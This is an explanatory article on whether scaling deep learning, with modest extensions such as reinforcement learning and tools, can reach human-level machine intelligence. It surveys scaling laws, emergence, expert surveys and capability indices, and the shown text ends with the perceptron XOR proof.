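# Whether incremental deep learning methods can reach difficult cognitive tasks

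## What do optimists and pessimists disagree about?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Nearly all prominent AI systems of the 2020s use it, including ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have disagreed for years about what it can achieve. Optimists expect larger networks, with modest improvements to current methods, to handle even the most demanding cognitive tasks, such as planning a long project or finding new mathematics. Pessimists expect these methods to stall because they lack an essential idea. Both labels refer only to what people expect deep learning to achieve, not to whether the outcome would be good.

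The usual standard is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that matches people on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Many writers prefer the looser term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for much the same thing.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function; the next layer of units takes the results as its inputs. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. During training the network processes an example, a loss function measures how far the output falls from the desired one, and the backpropagation algorithm works out how the loss L would change if each weight w moved a little. Every weight then takes a small step downhill:

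w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of each step. Engineers repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. The network develops its representations because they lower the loss, without anyone telling it what an edge or a verb is.

A large language model applies this recipe to text. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 1.39; if training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that lets each position in a text draw on the earlier ones. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*,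 an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, describes how developers then found that they could improve these models by enlarging them, to hundreds of billions of parameters.

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text in a way that resembles its training data. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model makes several attempts at a task, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, reinforcement learning can reward a solution that nobody has written down, as long as a person or an automatic check can verify it.

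A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. It helps because a transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing a thousand tokens of working allows far more computation than replying immediately, and later steps can build on earlier ones. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Their improvement comes partly from inference compute, the computation a model does while answering.

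### Three answers to one question

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a crux of the AGI debate is whether scaling existing architectures with more computation and data will suffice or whether AGI requires something fundamentally new. But people give at least three different answers, and much of the arguing comes from people attacking one answer while their opponents defend another.

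The boldest claim is that scaling alone is enough, meaning more parameters, data and computation with no change of method. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came close to this claim in 2022. In a passage that *Position* (2026) quotes, they wrote that an agent capable of many tasks and easy to adapt to more "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* accepts that scaling works but argues that each further increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, and it recommends building agentic systems on top of the models.

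That recommendation fits a more moderate view, that scaling with modest extensions is enough. Developers would keep gradient-trained networks at the core and add reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools or a better architecture. Most optimists hold some version of this view.

The remaining answer is that AGI needs a new kind of method. Sublime (2025) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks of any size are poor candidates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes an even stronger version of this view, in which present architectures may be unable even to invent their successors.

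In March 2025, Fortune (2025) contrasted the confident forecasts of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with the pessimism of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had told the news agency AFP that merely enlarging language models would never produce human-level AI. LeCun rejects pure scaling and language models as the route to that goal, but he remains committed to deep learning. His own proposal, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is a neural network that learns by gradient descent to predict abstract summaries of its input instead of the next word.

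Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the field's best-known critic, declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. Someone could agree with that and still expect scaling plus reinforcement learning to succeed. Marcus rejects this more moderate view too, but for other reasons. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to the fast, reflexive half of human thought and classical AI to the deliberate half. He urged researchers to explore combining the two, but warned that even this would get them only part of the way.

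The confusion is clearest in Marcus's response to Altman, who said he would bet on another new architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM, an older network design for text. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim to know how to build AGI, and as a sign that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling. He has a point about pure scaling. But the LSTM and the transformer are both deep networks trained by gradient descent, so a successor of the same kind would still be deep learning. Calling it a "breakthrough" doesn't settle whether it would be a *modest* extension. Altman also proposed using AI to help find the new architecture, which assumes that present systems are capable of helping.

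Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said the company is "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, and R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* printed his case next to Marcus's rebuttal. By AGI, Brockman meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though with uneven abilities. He said better pretraining had made the later stages of training easier, when the model tries ideas and learns from its mistakes. Marcus, who had a largely different system in mind, replied that people had been telling him for 25 years that a little more data would bring a solution the next year.

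People also disagree about how much the need for a new method matters. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that five years separated the transformer from ChatGPT and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Since the computers now exist, a laboratory that found a new paradigm in 2030 could give it enormous resources almost at once. If so, AGI could arrive quickly even if pessimists are right about deep learning.

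*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a project that aims to map the main hypotheses about advanced AI and how they depend on one another, in software that can take probability estimates. The map has six named paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a catch-all for unforeseen ones. "Current deep learning plus business-as-usual advancements" is the path in which large networks start nearly blank and improve by local search such as gradient descent. The others are evolutionary algorithms, hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI, approaches that lean on cognitive science, brain simulation, and systems that borrow the brain's low-level processes without copying a whole brain.

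Each path succeeds when both its hardware and its software are ready, and HLMI arrives with the earliest success:

arrival date = min over paths of max(hardware date, software date)

The modellers base their hardware estimates on five quantities, including the computation that evolution "used" to produce humans, the computation in one human childhood, and an extrapolation from existing deep learning systems. They identify two biases in the formula but do not know which is larger. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select one that was estimated too early, while waiting for the last missing ingredient pushes the estimate later. In this model, doubt about deep learning lowers the odds of only one path and does not affect the others.

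### Cremer's interviews

To learn the reasons behind experts' views on deep learning, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 for a study published in 2021. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science; the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered the limitations of deep learning as a route to HLMI, which she defined as a system or group of systems that performs like average adults on tests of the abilities needed for economic tasks. No such tests existed, so the interviewees had some freedom in choosing which abilities to discuss.

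She wanted a wide range of arguments and did not seek a representative sample, so her study cannot show how common any view was. One person also did all the interviewing and coding.

The interviewees named 40 limitations. Some are narrow and technical, such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an input flips the network's output. Others, such as conscious perception, are broad. The list also includes variable binding (attaching a value to a placeholder, so that one rule works for whatever fills it) and an insufficient ability to build and take apart sentences by the rules of grammar. Cremer kept each expert's own terminology, and several entries overlap, so there are fewer than 40 separate obstacles. Parts of the list are also dated. The interviews ended before OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and recent language models can produce grammatical sentences.

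Everyone interviewed thought deep learning was useful. The optimists were impressed that networks find good representations without human preconceptions and perform well on test data. They thought it plausible that researchers already had the foundational insights, that trial and error could do the rest without much theory, and that new skills such as planning might emerge from scale alone. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". This claim is more guarded than it sounds, because evolution used an immense amount of compute.

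The pessimists often drew on what they knew of animal minds. They rarely believed that data and computation alone would produce new skills, and they considered scaling infeasible or wasteful because a network needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. They treated past success as weak evidence, since the easy applications might be nearly used up. They also complained that benchmarks were poor and that failures went unpublished. Optimists tended to think that deep learning would either acquire whatever insight the pessimists thought was missing or turn out not to need it.

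Cremer then looked for issues that both camps cited in support of opposite conclusions, and found five.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively. Optimists think they do, and cite the useful features that networks discover on their own. Pessimists think networks pick up surface regularities and lack disentangled representations, in which, for example, an object's shape and colour can vary separately.

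Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether the way networks generalise is encouraging. Optimists point to high scores on examples held back from training. But these examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so pessimists want to see networks succeed on different kinds of cases.

*Causal models.* Cremer asked whether it is necessary, possible and feasible to build compressed, explanatory models of the world with deep learning, which are three separate questions. An optimist may think that networks will learn such models or that HLMI does not need them. A pessimist may think that HLMI does need them and that networks cannot get them from correlations. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

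*Emergence of planning.* Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether long-term, hierarchical planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough. Optimists see no reason why planning should differ from other skills that came with scale. Pessimists suspect that the system may instead learn rules of thumb that look like planning until the situation changes. Cremer proposed tests to distinguish real planning from such rules.

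Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether learning requires intervening in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support this. The outlook is good if recorded data is enough, or if networks can learn by trial and error in the world as they do in games, but poor if understanding depends on real experiments, which are slow and expensive, and present methods need too many of them.

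The disagreement was partly verbal, because interviewees used "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses and did not agree on what counts as deep learning. As a remedy, Cremer proposed joint experiments in which pessimists would set tasks that could change their minds and optimists would try to solve them with deep learning.

### A critic's list and a survey

Marcus's *Deep Learning* had already raised many of these doubts in 2018, in a list of ten. Marcus wrote that deep learning needs a lot of data, transfers poorly to new situations, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference, is opaque, integrates badly with prior knowledge, cannot inherently tell causation from correlation, relies on the world staying largely stable, gives answers that people cannot fully trust, and is hard to engineer with. The list is fairly typical of the pessimists'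 case, but some items matter more than others. A real inability to learn causes or hierarchies would limit what deep learning can do, while opacity and awkward engineering only make it unpleasant to rely on. Marcus proposed supplementing deep learning rather than abandoning it.

The figure usually cited for how many researchers agree comes from a panel study published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The headline is narrower than the survey question, which concerned "current AI approaches" and not language models in particular. That phrase is also ambiguous, so a respondent who expected scaling plus one good new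 training method to succeed could still have answered "unlikely".

The sample also calls for caution. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, while 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew a similar proportion, the 76% is a share of roughly 170 to 260 people, who chose both to take the survey and to answer those questions.

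In the reasoning chapter's survey, 61.8% of respondents said symbolic techniques (explicit symbols and rules, as in classical AI) would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. This helps clarify what the doubters think is missing, since these respondents believe a different kind of system is needed. Of all respondents, 79% called reasoning relevant to their own research.

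Expert opinion had long been scattered. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, recently reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents could select several approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Of the respondents, 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, and 32.5% chose methods that nobody yet knew.

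The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so its respondents had seen the first reasoning models at most. No later survey appears to have repeated the question. The closest to an update is a report from AI100, Stanford's long-running study of the field. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, wrote in November that the study had found scaling to be hitting limits. Transformer's article of the same year concluded nearly the opposite, that there was little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon, though it also described leading researchers leaving to build something else. A survey of AI researchers that Sandle (2026) covered in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but people can hold that view whether or not they expect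 present methods to reach AGI.

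## Why might scaling and modest extensions be enough?

Optimists start from the fact that developers can predict, before training a language model, how far its loss will fall if they give it more parameters and more text. Most of their arguments are for the separate claim that a falling loss leads to human-level abilities.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, in which each doubling of an input shrinks the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data and computation. A 40-fold change in the network's ratio of width to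 depth made only a slight difference when the number of parameters stayed the same.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. Their results implied that a laboratory with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

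Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. They attributed the difference from Kaplan's result partly to his learning-rate schedule, which did not adapt to the length of each run, and partly to his reliance on very small models. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

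Their formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because a writer may choose any of several reasonable words. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

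For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about 100 times the computation, gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

A hundredfold increase in computation halves only the part of the loss that training can remove. That is a lot of computation for the improvement, but the improvement is predictable.

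*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected these constants. It recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, and with the unrounded values the two losses above become about 1.97 and 1.89. The corrected formula agrees better with Chinchilla's practical advice of 20 tokens per parameter than the original did, which implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that this advice held up when the analysis was perturbed.

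The estimate of E, however, rose by about 0.13. That is as large as the whole gain from the hundredfold increase in computation, so researchers know the slope of the curve much better than they know how much further it can fall. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their trend to break down at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, but that forecast assumed that developers would add data slowly, and Hoffmann's results soon gave developers reason to add it faster.

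Developers have since gone well past Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but a company that will run a model billions of times may prefer to train a smaller one on more data, because it costs less per answer.

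### Does a lower loss mean new abilities?

When loss falls from 1.94 to 1.81, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. These small gains multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model gives the true text a probability more than 200,000 times higher. The fall in loss doesn't show where the improvement came from. It could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation everywhere, or from a few tokens, such as the last line of a proof, that the smaller model could not predict.

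Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress on the loss might hide qualitative changes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected apparent examples of such changes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a set of short arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

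The most instructive case for scaling is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design once Google had scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so the problem had been too little scale. One case cannot show that scale would fix every suspected flaw, but it is a good reason to distrust the inference that an approach cannot do a task because the largest model fails at it.

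In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so all-or-nothing marking makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump. According to Quanta Magazine, when the Stanford team gave credit for partly correct sums instead, the improvement became gradual and predictable.

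Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and that the loss on six of their emergent tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appear in classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks where performance still jumps under partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) questions whether the smoother measures are the right ones. Answering a multiple-choice question requires telling the correct option from the wrong ones, and a model can raise the correct option's probability without getting any better at that. The paper proposes that an ability appears once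 the pretraining loss falls below some threshold, regardless of the number of parameters.

A more recent explanation involves luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, runs that differ only in their random starting weights split into those that learn the task and those that don't. Greater scale makes learning the task more likely, but a plot of one run at each size can look like a sudden breakthrough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects the jumps to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens it must attend to for a task. Its experiments used models of at most 410 million parameters, so it is unclear how much luck matters in frontier models. If it does matter there, a single failed run at a given size is weak evidence of a ceiling, and companies can rarely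 afford to train their largest models twice.

Evidence on how well loss predicts performance is mixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks in which a measure closely related to loss had a correlation of about −0.95 with test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a simple linear trend only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. These results are compatible if broad averages rise smoothly while scores on individual tasks jump, stall or fall. Optimists can fairly say that lower loss brings better models in general, but not that a particular missing ability will appear at the next size.

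### The general arguments

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation eventually beat programs with human knowledge built in. He singled out search and learning as the methods that keep improving as computers get more powerful.

This pattern is impressive, but it comes from a handful of cases, and people had to invent the winning methods too. Convolutional networks and transformers have structure that their designers chose. The lesson favours general methods over hand-built knowledge, but it does not identify which general method is good enough. Sutton's essay is the best-known one in favour of scaling, and most people cite it to defend language models, but he does not think these models are good enough. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh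 Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, makes a bolder claim. The strong version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. In Branwen's account, a model that predicts text first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then which facts go together. Once it has learned these easier patterns, it can only lower its loss further by predicting the harder tokens correctly, which requires something like reasoning.

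*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this argument as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that a model has to grasp the gene-centred view of evolution to predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, and that models trained on code become better at reasoning in ordinary language. The Skeptic replies that having a compressed record of other people's discoveries is different from being able to make discoveries, since Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and merely knowing relativity does not make a person more intelligent.

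A perfect predictor of human text would plausibly need most of the abilities in dispute. Patel agrees, writing that a model that reached the irreducible loss, E, could automate most cognitive labour. But under the scaling law, loss approaches E only as both parameters and data go to infinity. A sceptic can therefore accept Branwen's account of what a perfect predictor would need while denying that any feasible amount of text would produce one.

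In a 2016 essay on what he called "prosaic" AI, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, by combining large networks trained with known methods and some simple mechanisms such as memory. He claimed only that this was possible, and took it as a reason to study how to make existing kinds of systems safe. His claim is hard to fault, but it gives little help in estimating how likely this outcome is.

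Optimists also appeal to the brain, a physical network of fairly uniform units that acquires language, mathematics and much else by learning. Patel's Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. In rodents, by contrast, species with larger brains have fewer neurons than a primate brain of the same mass would. Perhaps primates happened to evolve a brain architecture that scales well, much as transformers scale better than LSTMs, and the human brain is mostly a larger version of it.

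The brain proves that some learning system of feasible size can reach human intelligence, but not that gradient descent on text can. Brains may use different learning rules, they act on their surroundings while they learn, evolution gave them a good deal of structure in advance, and they need far less data. The Believer counts the genome as a kind of pretraining, which may be right but makes the brain a worse example of *simple* learning. Patel himself put the odds at 70% that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would produce AGI by 2040, and 30% that language models and anything roughly similar would fail.

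### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

In December 2023, Patel's Skeptic could still say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a language model's underlying abilities. His Believer expected it to work once models could occasionally solve a hard problem. If a model succeeded 1 time in 100, training could reward that success and raise the rate to 10 in 100, then 90, and developers would move on to harder problems.

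Reasoning models learn in much this way, from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. An attempt scores 1 if it ends in a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, the training program then compares each attempt with the whole group of attempts at the same problem:

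advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. The advantage determines how far training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt, so nobody has to grade the individual steps. But if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

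In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported applying this procedure to a pretrained model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also grew longer during training, though the developers had not rewarded length.

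That refutes the view that reinforcement learning only changes a model's style, but it leaves open whether training creates new abilities or makes existing ones reliable. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues gave base models hundreds of attempts per problem and found that they eventually solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. A month later researchers at Nvidia reported, in *ProRL*, that longer training on more varied tasks did produce solutions that the base model never found. The difference could matter a great deal for discovering new things. It may matter less than it seems for economic purposes, since an employer can't use a model that gets the right answer once in 200 tries and can't identify which answer was right.

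Giving a model more compute when it answers a question also helps. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, scored higher on difficult mathematics when it spent longer on each problem. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, Noam Brown of OpenAI has said that letting a poker program spend 20 seconds on a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This gain shows why developers were eager to try the approach, but the ratio will not carry over to writing a legal brief, because poker has fixed rules and a clear score.

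Tools can do work that neural networks do badly or cannot do at all. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a short program. The surrounding software runs the program and inserts the output into the text, and the model continues from there. This lets the model multiply long numbers with a program instead of predicting the digits, and find its own mistakes by running tests. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its small reasoning model o4-mini scored 92.7% on that year's AIME mathematics exam without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter.

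Evidence in Wei and colleagues' paper suggests that these extensions depend on scale, although people sometimes present them as what companies turned to when scaling failed. In the experiments the paper covers, asking for a chain of thought worked better than asking for an immediate answer only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on instructions harmed a model with 8 billion parameters but helped one with 68 billion. Later training methods have made both techniques work in much smaller models, so these thresholds are out of date. But reinforcement learning still needs a base model good enough to succeed occasionally.

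### Objections to further scaling

The finite supply of text limits how much larger networks can improve. With the data held at 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula with Hoffmann's constants gives even an infinitely large network a loss of 1.85. Increasing both the network and the text tenfold gives a lower loss, 1.81. Patel's Skeptic estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations, and that the world has about 100,000 times too little good text to train it. These figures are unreliable because they extend a fitted curve over many orders of magnitude, but the underlying worry is sound. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, the research institute behind the Chinchilla correction, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

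Optimists reply that models can generate their own training data. Dario Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect data to be a blocker, but he gave no details. Reinforcement learning has since provided one source of data, because a model can make as many new attempts at each problem as a developer wants to pay for. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and models have improved at both. There is less reason to expect it to work in subjects where even experts take years to find out who was right.

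Longer reasoning also raises costs, because developers pay for training once but for inference every time someone asks a question. OpenAI's chart for o1, as the Obsolete Newsletter pointed out, used a logarithmic scale for computation and a linear one for accuracy, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the computation required. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined such charts and estimated that developers needed about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He inferred that much of the recent progress came from letting models think longer, and that continuing this way would become expensive.

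Epoch AI, by contrast, found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Ord and Epoch are measuring different things, and both can be right, since the next improvement can get more expensive while the price of the last one falls. An ability could therefore be too expensive for most uses when it first appears and be in ordinary use a couple of years later, if prices keep falling at anything like this rate. They may not, because Epoch's fastest declines covered a short period.

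GPT-4.5 became the favourite example of pessimists about scaling. In November 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at coding. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at 30 times GPT-4o's price per input token, and many users could not see what they were getting for the extra money.

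Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that GPT-4.5 had used about ten times the pretraining computation of GPT-4. Patel put the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at a hundredfold. With Hoffmann's constants, a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's computation lowers the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, a little over half the reduction from a hundredfold increase. The scaling law therefore predicts a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the people GPT-4.5 surprised had expected more than the law predicts. This is only a partial defence of scaling, because a pessimist can answer that the law predicts very little improvement for a great deal of money.

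OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Pure scaling helped a lot, and reinforcement learning helped much more at a fraction of the price. This result counts against the claim that scaling alone is enough, but it supports the more moderate optimists, who expected to need both.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to popularise scaling, now doubts that more scaling will be enough. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, quoted by Transformer, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He had told Reuters something similar a year earlier, though that time he placed the age of scaling in the 2010s. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out at the time that his new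 company, Safe Superintelligence, had much less money than its rivals and would benefit if investors came to value ideas over computers. The executives who defend scaling have at least as strong an interest in the opposite view, so comparing motives does little to show who is right.

Sutskever's main reason for doubting the current approach in the 2025 interview was that models generalise far worse than people, and that making them a hundred times larger would not transform them. He still expected neural networks to handle difficult cognitive tasks, perhaps within 5 to 20 years, using a training method he declined to describe. Nobody can judge whether that method would count as a modest extension until someone publishes it.

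### Epoch's capabilities index

If progress were stalling, it should show up in test scores, but any single benchmark becomes useless once models approach 100%. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It treats each model as having one level of capability C and each benchmark as having a difficulty D and a steepness k, and it fits all of these so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

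A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models have taken some of the same tests, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark is informative about both.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. Epoch gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, gives that model a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Another Epoch page from the same month puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows no slowdown during the period when critics announced one, and no further acceleration since.

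The faster rate began at roughly the time that companies turned to reasoning models, so reinforcement learning may have contributed to it. The index cannot confirm this because it does not distinguish between gains from larger networks, longer thinking, and training on problems that resemble the test. Its units are also arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by assigning values to two reference models, so a score of 167 cannot be read as a percentage of the way to human ability, and no score corresponds to HLMI.

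A single number is also a good measure of progress only if abilities rise together. They mostly have, at least on the tests researchers give models, which tend to be short and easy to mark. Cremer's interviewees complained that abilities often have no good test. A model could lack such an ability entirely and still set a record on the index.

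## Can it be proved that trained networks will fall short?

A benchmark failure may last only until the next model comes out. A mathematical proof would be much harder to overturn, and researchers have published proofs about the limits of neural networks since the 1960s. Most of the theorems are correct. People mainly disagree about whether the systems in them resemble the ones developers build.

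### Perceptrons

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed the neural networks of their day. The simplest perceptron is a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Such a unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose that some weights w₁ and w₂ worked. Then all four of these would have to hold:

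- inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the inequalities, so training can't find them.

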